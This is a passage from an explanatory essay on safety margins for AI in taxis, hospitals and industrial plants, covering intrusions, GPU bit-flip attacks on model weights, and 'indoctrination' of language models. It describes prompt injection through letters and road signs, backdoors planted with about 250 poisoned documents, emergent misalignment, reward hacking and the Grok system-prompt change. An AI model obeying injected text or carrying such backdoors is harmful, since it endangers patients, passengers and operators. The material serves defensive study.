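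Silent corruption falls between random and systematic faults. A defective chip may fail only with particular numbers at a particular temperature, so for that chip the fault is almost systematic. But the chip next to it usually has no defect, or a different one, so comparing their outputs can still reveal the error. A design flaw would be in both chips, and the comparison would not detect it.

A model's measured failure rate is still useful if the operator states the conditions in which it was measured and doesn't multiply the rates of several copies as if the copies failed independently. An insurer could use it to predict next year's claims from the same taxis in the same city, but not claims after the operator updates the model or moves the fleet.

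## Intrusion: when an outsider takes control

Two computers rarely fail at random in the same second, but an intruder can switch off both at once, and can wait until the taxi is on a motorway to do it. The chance of both computers failing at random is therefore a poor guide to the risk of intrusion, which depends on who wants to attack, what they can reach and how much work it takes. People were breaking into safety-critical systems before those systems contained trained models, so the pre-AI baseline already includes some risk of intrusion.

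### Two takeovers before AI

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from a house several miles away, while a journalist who had agreed to the experiment drove it on a motorway near St. Louis. They got in over the mobile-phone network through the entertainment system, which was indirectly connected to the wiring that carries commands to the engine and brakes. They cut the drive to the wheels in moving traffic and later disabled the brakes in a car park. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to correct the software.

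The Jeep's design happened to limit what the hackers could do. It accepted steering commands from a computer only in reverse and at low speed, because the function was meant for parking. A driverless taxi has to accept steering and braking commands from its computer at every speed, and has nobody in the driver's seat to pull the handbrake.

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate from the computers that normally run the plant, and their only job is to shut it down in dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure. The intruders used malicious software called Triton, which could rewrite the controllers' programs. A key switch on the controllers should have prevented this, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes. Each controller has three processors that check one another. A mistake in the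 attack made a check fail, so the controllers shut the plant down, which exposed the intrusion. Nobody was hurt, but anyone who can disable the safety controllers can then cause an accident that no automatic shutdown will stop.

Certifiers had approved this type of controller for use up to SIL 3, but the calculated figure behind that level did not measure how hard the controllers were to reprogram. A new system only as secure as this plant was would have the same weakness in its last line of defence.

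### Points of entry

An intruder can steal something, alter it, disable it or command it, depending on where they get in.

| Point of entry | What an intruder could do | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Steal or alter them | Nobody can tell by reading the numbers that one is wrong |
| Software supply chain | Alter a product before the operator receives it | Ready-made models and training data from more suppliers |
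| Sensors and networks | Replace or block readings, or send false commands | More connections, and fewer people watching |
| Operator accounts | Command the system or change its settings | Control of a whole fleet from one account, and accounts for AI agents |
| Safety equipment | Disable it | A temptation to let AI make the safety decisions too |

Stealing the taxi's weights doesn't hurt anyone immediately, but it lets the thief test thousands of altered stop signs on their own copy until one fools it, without going near a taxi. A taxi company also has to put a copy of its model in every car, where a thief can reach it with simple tools. SecurityWeek points out that a thief can leave the original file untouched, so the owner may never notice, and that an intruder who alters the weights of a model in a factory could disrupt production.

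The supply chain has grown because few operators build their own models. A hospital may buy a scanner whose maker adapted a model from a second company, using software libraries from a third. An intruder at any of the three could reach the hospital. (Poisoned training data can enter the same way without any break-in, as the warfarin example showed.)

AI also creates network connections in places that had few. Operational technology is the programmable equipment that controls physical systems such as pumps and traffic lights. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance written by the American cybersecurity agency CISA with agencies from six other countries, notes that some of this equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Once inside, an intruder can replace a camera's images or a pressure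 reading, and even a competent model will then make the wrong decision.

An operator's account is often the easiest way in, since a stolen password works however carefully the software was written. With it, an intruder could redirect every taxi at once or change an AI assistant's standing instructions. AI agents have their own accounts and permissions, and CISA recommends that logs distinguish an AI's actions from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, investigators may not be able to tell whether a person, the AI or someone using the AI's account opened a valve.

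CISA advises that operators of safety equipment should almost certainly not let large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make safety decisions, because these models may be unreliable and can invent information. The advice also helps against intruders. If a simple pressure switch can close a valve without relying on the AI, someone who takes over the AI still has to defeat the switch.

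### Bit flips that an attacker causes

An intruder can also cause what looks like a hardware fault. Reading some rows of memory cells very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker can use it to change someone else's data without permission to write to it.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to demonstrate this on a separate graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000, in *GPUHammer*. They found only eight bits they could flip in the parts of the memory they tested, and tried four of them on five image-recognition models stored in FP16. Two of the four lined up with the first exponent bit of a weight, the bit that turned 0.5 into 32,768 in the earlier example. Flipping just one of these two cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80% to under 0.1%. Flipping the other two, which lined up with fraction bits, made almost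 no difference.

These figures are the worst result from 50 attempts on each model, with the flip hitting a different weight each time. With one of the damaging bits, an attacker would have needed only eight attempts on average to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy. Such a collapse is easy to detect, because the computer can run a stored test picture every second and stop if the answer is wrong. But a subtler change that affects only one kind of road sign would pass this test.

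The attack relied on the attacker and the victim sharing a GPU, as customers of a cloud service may, and on error-correcting memory being off. Turning on error correction fixed the single-bit flips. It also slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for a hospital. However, *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers that supplied vulnerable GPUs with error correction off by default.

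*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) soon overcame this protection. It increased the number of flips on the same type of card, with error correction off, from 16 per gigabyte to about 114,000. With that many flips, two or three sometimes occur in the same small group of bits. The usual code can't correct two, and three may pass as correct data. With error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, whereas the computer in the earlier voting example failed by chance once in 100,000 hours. Each uncorrectable error disabled the GPU until somebody reset it. The researchers also used such errors to take full control of the computer that contained the GPU.

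NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer. It issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, and the researchers plan to publish their code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, passed the warning on to its members and noted that error correction had stopped the earlier attacks.

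Lin and colleagues tested the new attack on four workstation cards of one generation, and it worked on all of them. It caused no bit flips on the newer cards they tried or on cards with other types of memory. As defenses, they suggest stronger error-correcting codes and memory that counts how often each row is read. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

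The simplest defence is not to share the GPU with strangers. A taxi's computer normally runs only the operator's programs, so an attacker would first have to get a program onto it, and by then might have easier ways to do harm. A hospital that rents computing power is more exposed, because other customers' programs may run on the same GPU.

### A margin that shrinks with time

The A6000 cards lost their margin between the two attacks because the attackers got better, even though the cards hadn't changed. The same can happen to any system that stays in service for years, and AI may speed this up by doing work that used to need an expert.

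The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures how much of this work AI can do alone. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies a method like METR's to tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. It estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold a year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or almost threefold growth a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

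The estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI also limited how much text a model could process per task, to keep results comparable across years. The limit leads to understating what the newest models can do, because without it they succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon.

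AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising whole attacks. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first foothold to full success. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first to finish "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, so it is closer to the Triton case than "The Last Ones" is.

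Unlike a brake, an attack can be useful even if it succeeds only 30% of the time, because the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, five give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). On a real network, though, each failed attempt might alert somebody. The ranges had no active defenders, and the models started with access, so the results don't show how often the models would succeed against a well-run plant. The results are still relevant to real networks, since AI agents have broken into real companies' networks during tests with no attacker directing them.

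The length of a task also does not measure how much harm an attack can do. Copying a customer database might take an expert a week and injure nobody, while someone with a stolen password can turn off a pump in a minute. Task length does not convert into money either. If breaking into the taxi costs €500,000 today, we cannot assume that the cost will fall to a sixth every year, because an attack may also need a bribed employee, a stolen car or a lot of luck.

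Still, the trend towards cheaper attacks is clear enough to plan for. Suppose better tools halve the cost of breaking into the taxi each year, while the likely attackers go on spending up to €100,000. The factor of safety falls from 5 to 2.5 after one year, 1.25 after two and about 0.6 after three. By then the attackers can afford the break-in, yet a car may stay in use for fifteen years and a chemical plant for forty. A beam that nobody overloads can keep most of its strength for decades, but the operator of a car or plant has to keep raising the cost of an attack just to maintain the margin.

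### Security levels for model weights

A more detailed security requirement specifies which attackers a system should withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels for the most advanced AI models, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Assumed effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
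| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

To decide what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. Closing off one kind of attack does little against the others. Some are cheaper than security professionals tend to think. A $180 USB cable, for instance, can give an outsider full remote control of a device. Another method is to steal an extra, less secure copy of the data. This remains a problem because developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*,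 a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

RAND also warns against judging security by the full cost of an attack. A state that has already developed a way into a popular browser can reuse it for much less than it first cost. The €500,000 estimate for the taxi may therefore hold for a criminal who starts from nothing, but a government that broke into a similar car last year might pay €20,000.

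The levels cover only theft. Theft is the main danger with a chatbot that could help someone build a weapon, but taxi passengers have more to fear from someone who alters the model or switches it off. A taxi company could reach a high level and still accept a forged update.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for level 5, goes further and aims to protect models from alteration and disruption as well as theft. It requires the developer's network to be unreachable from the internet, and the weights to be kept in an isolated part of that network that runs only approved, signed programs. It also requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the isolated part, in case every other measure fails. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to copy a one-terabyte model. A ten-gigabyte model, which a car's computer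 might be able to hold, would take 22 hours.

The draft aims to let the leading developers reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and some of the hardware it calls for does not exist yet. A taxi service could not work this way, since its cars have to be on the street and receive updates. But the service could still require level 5 protection, or something close to it, for the building where it trains and signs the model, because one intruder there could affect every car.

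The attackers in the table may also become more capable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly powerful. If one person with $10,000 can soon do what used to take a crime syndicate, a system built for level 2 will no longer keep that person out. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to developers' research know-how and lists 44 ways to steal it.

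### The margin against intrusion

Isolation keeps an intruder in one part of a system from reaching the others. If the Jeep's entertainment system had not been connected to the brakes, taking it over would have been only a nuisance. For industrial plants, CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no persistent connection back in. An AI that predicts when a generator will need repair can work this way, so an intruder who controls it can give the engineers bad advice but cannot operate the generator.

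This arrangement doesn't suit an AI that has to act. The taxi's model must command the brakes, and the control room must be able to reach the car. Isolation then means keeping connections few and putting a simple filter on each. The filter on the control room's connection might accept "pull over" but never "ignore the brakes". Complete separation from outside networks can also fail, since an employee can carry in an infected device.

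Least privilege means that each person and program has only the permissions their work requires. Suppose 40 operators look after 1,000 taxis. If each account can command only 25 cars, one stolen password endangers those 25 rather than the whole fleet. Commands to the whole fleet could require two people, as critical operations on a model do in the draft for level 5. The drawback is that in an emergency, an operator may need to help a car that only an absent colleague can command.

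#### Signed weights and updates

A digital signature lets a car check who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The developer's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The car calculates the fingerprint again and uses the matching public key to check the signature. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the car rejects the file. The car should also reject old versions, even correctly signed ones, or an intruder could reinstall one with a known weakness.

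A signature doesn't protect against an intruder who has the secret key or who altered the model before the developer signed it. A signature check at start-up also misses changes made after the car has loaded the file, such as the Rowhammer attack's changes to weights in memory, so the car needs to recheck the weights from time to time. To limit the harm from a bad update with a valid signature, the operator can install each update in ten cars and wait a few days before sending it to the other 990.

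#### Detection and manual operation

Operators need a record of normal behaviour to detect an intruder. CISA advises them to log what goes into and out of each AI component, set limits for safe behaviour and keep a known good state to restore. An alarm's usefulness depends on how quickly somebody can act on it. If staff notice an intrusion after two minutes, they may be able to protect the rest of the fleet, but a hijacked taxi moving at 50 km/h will already have travelled 1.7 kilometres.

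When an AI is under attack, the safest response may be to disconnect it. CISA's voluntary guidance recommends that operators be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and that they demand that suppliers let them disable AI features and run equipment without a constant internet connection.

Manual control is only a safeguard if enough people can still do the work. Suppose a plant needs twelve people per shift to run by hand, and the owner cuts the shift to four after installing AI. The plan for manual operation remains, but each shift is now eight people too small to carry it out. CISA also warns that the remaining staff may lose their skills. An owner who relies on manual operation for safety has to pay for regular practice and a way to call in extra workers, which uses up some of the savings from AI.

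An intruder can also exploit the safe state. A taxi that pulls over whenever it loses contact with the control room protects its passenger, but someone who jams the radio link across a city could stop 1,000 taxis at once and block ambulances. Shutting down a power grid or a ventilator may be the harm the attacker wants. The taxis need to be able to finish a trip without the control room, and the grid needs local controls that keep working without the AI.

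### How AI helps defenders

The same AI abilities that help an intruder find a weakness can help the owner find it first. AISI notes that defenders report significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on using AI for this. Defenders have the source code, can search it before the product goes on sale, and can repair a flaw in every car with one update.

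Suppose the taxi's software contains 20 exploitable flaws, and the developer uses a model that finds 16 of them. After the developer fixes those, an attacker with the same model will probably find little, because it will tend to miss the same four. (Shared blind spots are a weakness when three computers vote, but here they help the defender.) An attacker with next year's model may find the other four, so the developer has to repeat the search with each new model and needs access to that model no later than attackers get it.

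After a flaw is found, someone still has to repair it. A website's owner can install a repair the same afternoon, while a chemical plant may have to wait for its next maintenance stop. If the plant stops every two years, a flaw found at a random time stays open for a year on average. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow sixfold in that year. Large defensive projects can also be slow. Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ is building a national cyber-defence system with AI that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

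AI probably helps defenders when a system can be updated quickly, and attackers when the equipment is old and hard to change. A driverless taxi could be easy to defend in this way, as long as its owner keeps paying for updates. Much of the machinery in power stations and water works is old and hard to change. Before connecting AI to it, the owner should assume that intruders will find flaws faster than engineers can repair them, and should keep a safeguard that no network can reach, such as a pressure switch or a hand-operated valve.

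## Indoctrination: changing the rules a system follows

The people who attacked the Saudi plant had to break into its network before they could rewrite the safety controllers, but an attacker may only need to send a letter to change the rules a language model follows. Suppose a hospital uses a model to read referral letters and draft prescriptions for a doctor to sign. The hospital's rule is to check kidney function before suggesting certain drugs. If a letter says that patients from the referring clinic don't need this check, and the model skips it, the sender has changed the rule the model follows.

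### What counts as indoctrination

Indoctrination means changing the rules or values a system acts on by teaching it, telling it or giving it something to read. The attacker needs no forbidden access, because the new rule arrives through a channel meant for learning or reading. The attacker also has no authority over the rule. For example, a clinic may be allowed to tell a hospital about its patients but not to decide which checks the hospital makes.

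Someone who steals a password and alters a model's weights also changes its rules, but that is an intrusion rather than indoctrination. A sticker that makes a self-driving taxi misread a stop sign isn't indoctrination either, because the taxi's rule about stopping stays the same.

Legitimate retraining is hard to distinguish from indoctrination because the two can work in the same way. A taxi operator that wants its cars to leave cyclists more room may train the model on clips of drivers who do so. Someone who wants the cars to roll through stop signs can send in clips of drivers who do that. The difference is that the operator has the right to decide how its cars drive, but a computer can't verify that right from the clips the way it can check a password.

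False facts are a borderline case. If the letter gives a patient's weight as 80 kilograms instead of 50, the model may suggest too high a dose while still following all its rules. A pharmacist who trusted the letter would make the same mistake, and the hospital can prevent it by weighing the patient. This is ordinary deception, which I would separate from indoctrination, although some of the experiments below mix the two.

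### Why a language model can't separate instructions from data

Telephone companies once had a similar problem. Their networks carried control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. From the 1980s on, a standard called Signaling System 7 sent the commands on a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked (Schneier 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*).

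Databases had the same weakness. A website might insert a visitor's text directly into a command written in SQL, the language of many databases. A visitor who typed code instead of a name could make the database run it. Programmers now define the command first and pass the name separately, so the database never treats the name as part of the command.

No such repair exists for language models, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The hospital's instructions, the doctor's question and the referral letter are all part of that sequence, and the model processes them with the same calculations. Developers can put tags around the letter and train the model to distrust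 the tagged text. This makes the model less likely to obey instructions in the letter, but it still might.

Prompt injection attacks exploit this weakness with text in a document, web page or image that a model treats as an instruction. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the text comes from a third party rather than from the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. Indirect injection is the greater danger in the hospital, because the doctor who relies on the model may never read the letter closely.

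Most clerks would find it odd for a referral letter to give them orders, and would probably ask someone. People also obey forged letters, but one clerk may catch a letter that fooled another, whereas every hospital that runs the same model has the same weakness.

### How long the change lasts

In pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In service, the model reads whatever a conversation contains, and some systems also save notes for later. An attacker can use any of these channels to change the rules the system follows.

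| Channel | How the new rule gets in | How long it lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | A letter, web page or road sign | Until the conversation ends | Start a new conversation |
| Stored memory | A note the system saves and rereads | Until someone deletes the note | Find the note and delete it |
| Fine-tuning | Examples in a later round of training | As long as that version is in use | Return to an earlier version, or retrain |
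| Pretraining | Documents among the web text | Possibly through every version built on the model | Train further on clean data, or start again |

A change that lasts only one conversation can still kill a patient, because one wrong dose can be enough. When the change is saved to memory, its source is also lost. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that a system can later retrieve such material as if it were legitimate knowledge. In June, for example, the hospital's assistant might save a note that patients from one clinic don't need a kidney check. By September nobody remembers the letter, and the note looks like hospital policy. If the clinic sends 20 patients a week, about 260 will have missed the check by then. The paper adds that research so far doesn't show how common such cases are in practice.

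### Signs that a vehicle reads as commands

A vision-language model processes pictures and text together, so words in a picture can work like words in a prompt. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller open model. The models had to choose a safe roof for a drone to land on, find a particular police car from the air, or decide what a car should do next. The attacker could put a sign in view but could not touch the vehicle or its software.

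The researchers used a program to search for signs that worked across many pictures, then tested them on pictures the program had not used. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a drone | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
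| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

They also put printed signs in front of a small robotic car with another robot blocking its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to go ahead 4% of the time. That rate rose to 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. In one case, GPT-4o described the obstacle and noted a possible collision, but then took the sign to mean that it was safe to proceed.

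Not all of these cases are indoctrination. In the police-car test, the sign put police lettering on a civilian car, which might fool a person too. The robotic car is a better example, because the model detected the obstacle but followed the sign anyway. The sign had replaced the rule "stop when something is in the way" with "do what the sign says".

A driverless car can't ignore all text, because some of it comes from people with authority over the road. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a model that was told to drive ahead but turned right because of an advertisement. In another scene, it drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign. A human driver knows which sign came from road workers and which from an advertiser. The researchers' framework, which checked whether each sign was relevant, got both scenes right.

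GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones have similar trouble. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 vision-language models for use in wearable devices, including Gemini 3 Flash, and found that they struggled to tell text in the surroundings from what the user wanted. Vulnerability varied a lot between models, and stronger reasoning didn't necessarily help. Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models, so a model trained for driving might do better, but somebody would have to test it against signs like these.

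### How many poisoned documents are enough

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the model behaves. Researchers used to measure the amount an attacker would need as a percentage of the data, which made large models look safe. If that amount were 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of average length to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

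Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

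The models learned a backdoor from the documents, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger made the model write gibberish. The researchers measured success by the rise in the text's perplexity, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents worked about equally well in the smallest and largest models, even though they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest and only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more clean data.

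The same held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 harmless ones or 100,000. The model otherwise behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests, so an operator who didn't know the trigger would have had little reason to suspect anything.

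This lets an engineer roughly measure the margin against poisoning in number of documents. Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed and attacks with 250 succeeded, so a cautious designer would assume that a model can withstand only 100. If the developer's screening lets through at most 25 documents from any one attacker, the factor of safety is 4. A model twenty times larger, trained on twenty times more text, would have the same factor, though its developer would collect text from many more places where an attacker could plant documents.

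That figure applies only to a simple backdoor in fairly small models. A rule such as "skip the kidney check for this clinic" might need more or fewer documents. Souly and colleagues also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to publish them and hope that the developer collects them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

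### Emergent misalignment

A backdoor does what the attacker taught it, but some training changes a model's behavior far more than the training content would suggest. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

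In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer is less likely to notice, had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice.

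The researchers looked for the cause using a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable patterns. One pattern, which they called a toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that training on examples of bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, along with that character's other bad habits.

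Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with the patterns and kept finding stories about villains and domination. Removing all such text would be hard, and a model that had never read about villains might be worse at recognising them.

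#### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 6,000 examples and saw misalignment once 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) or 75% of the code (4,500 examples) was bad. Both counts are much higher than the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor. Training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code then removed nearly all of the misalignment.

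These results are less reassuring than they look. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of data that included 20% insecure code. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. With an added instruction to answer in a programming format, the share rose to 22.3%. For the newer GPT-4.1, it was 31.2%.

In another test, researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% containing fish were poisonous. The model answered normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, so a test that didn't mention fish would have missed the problem.

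Later training on good examples can also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. It then passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled programming, so passing those tests doesn't prove that a model has been repaired. This result doesn't directly contradict that of Wang and colleagues, who used secure code rather than general conversations.

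The effect is also weaker in some models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the original method on an open 32-billion-parameter coding model and found misalignment in 6.6% of its coherent answers. Still, a hospital could not accept a model that gave malicious advice in one out of fifteen answers.

Emergent misalignment counts as indoctrination when somebody plants the bad examples to cause it. If a careless contractor supplies the same examples by accident, the resulting model is the same, but the failure counts as misalignment. A developer can't always tell which happened, so the defences have to cover both.

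### Does a model believe what it is taught?

"Indoctrination" may be a misleading word for what happens to a language model, because it usually describes people who come to accept a doctrine without questioning it. The gibberish backdoor has nothing to do with belief, and a model that turns malicious only when someone mentions fishing doesn't behave like a fanatic.

Other models do seem to hold a doctrine, at least in their answers. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model cheats to score well in training. Learning to cheat made models misaligned more broadly, but less so when the training prompts described the cheating as acceptable. The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training a model on documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed that view when questioned directly, under hostile prompts and in debate.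 But the training did not prevent the broader misalignment, so the view did not shape the model's behaviour as a conviction would in a person.

People also profess beliefs they don't act on, and I think we can say what a model has learned without a theory of belief. Indoctrination, as defined here, requires only that the system's behaviour follows a new rule. The word becomes dangerous if it leads people to think they can find the rule by asking the model. A model that skips the kidney function check for one clinic may still answer that it always does the check, and that false answer need not be a deliberate lie.

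### Did propaganda sites groom chatbots?

The best-known claim of large-scale indoctrination concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, and concludes that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots rather than human readers. The test used 15 false stories, according to The Decoder, and nearly half of the answers identified the story as disinformation.

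Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". The people who coined the term were cautious about motive, writing only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. There is good evidence that the material spreads. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used the sites as sources, and many developers train models on Wikipedia.

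A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. It put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. All 34 citations came in answers to very specific questions, and none in answers about three widely debunked claims. They argue that if the network had changed the models in general, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false.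 Sadeghi told DW that even innocent questions had produced misinformation.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different questions and only some of the same chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary. A quick, informal test reported by UTS (2025), an Australian university, also found no Pravda citations. On this evidence, the claim that the network has corrupted chatbots in general looks exaggerated.

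However, a data void doesn't rule out an attacker, because someone can look for a subject that nobody covers and fill the gap on purpose. The chatbots also searched the web as they answered, so a citation doesn't show that the propaganda had entered the model's training. A chatbot that repeats a false story because it found nothing better may still be following its rule to report what its sources say. Most of what both studies measured is therefore deception rather than indoctrination.

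Data voids still matter in safety-critical work. There may be only three web pages about a rare interaction between two drugs, and one person could have written two of them. A hospital should give its model a fixed medical library to search and have it refuse to answer when the library has nothing on the subject.

### Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

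The Grok case looks like indoctrination because Grok followed a new rule in its system prompt, but it also involves a failure of access control. Unlike a mailbox or a web page, a system prompt is not open to the public. On xAI's account, somebody changed the prompt using access they had no right to use, much like the attacker who breaks into a server to plant training clips. The case fits the definition of intrusion exactly only if that person was an outsider.

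A model trained to distrust instructions in documents would still have followed this one, because models treat the system prompt as their most trusted source. The review that xAI promised addresses access to the prompt. Running a set of test questions on every new prompt would help catch bad rules whose effects are easy to notice, as Grok's remarks were. But a change that affected the dose of only one drug might go unnoticed for months.

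### The margin against indoctrination

#### Vetting the data

Developers can keep bad material out of training, but a percentage limit is no use against an attack that needs a fixed number of documents. If screening reduced suspicious text to 0.01% of 260 billion tokens, about 15,000 documents would remain, sixty times as many as the gibberish attack needed. A limit on how much each source can contribute makes more sense. The taxi operator might accept 20 clips per person and verify each person's identity, so that one sender can't pose as a hundred.

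Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data they use near the end of training. Their toxic persona pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, too few for the standard questions to reveal any misalignment. Developers could use the pattern as an early warning, at least for this known kind of change.

#### Ranking instructions and filtering text

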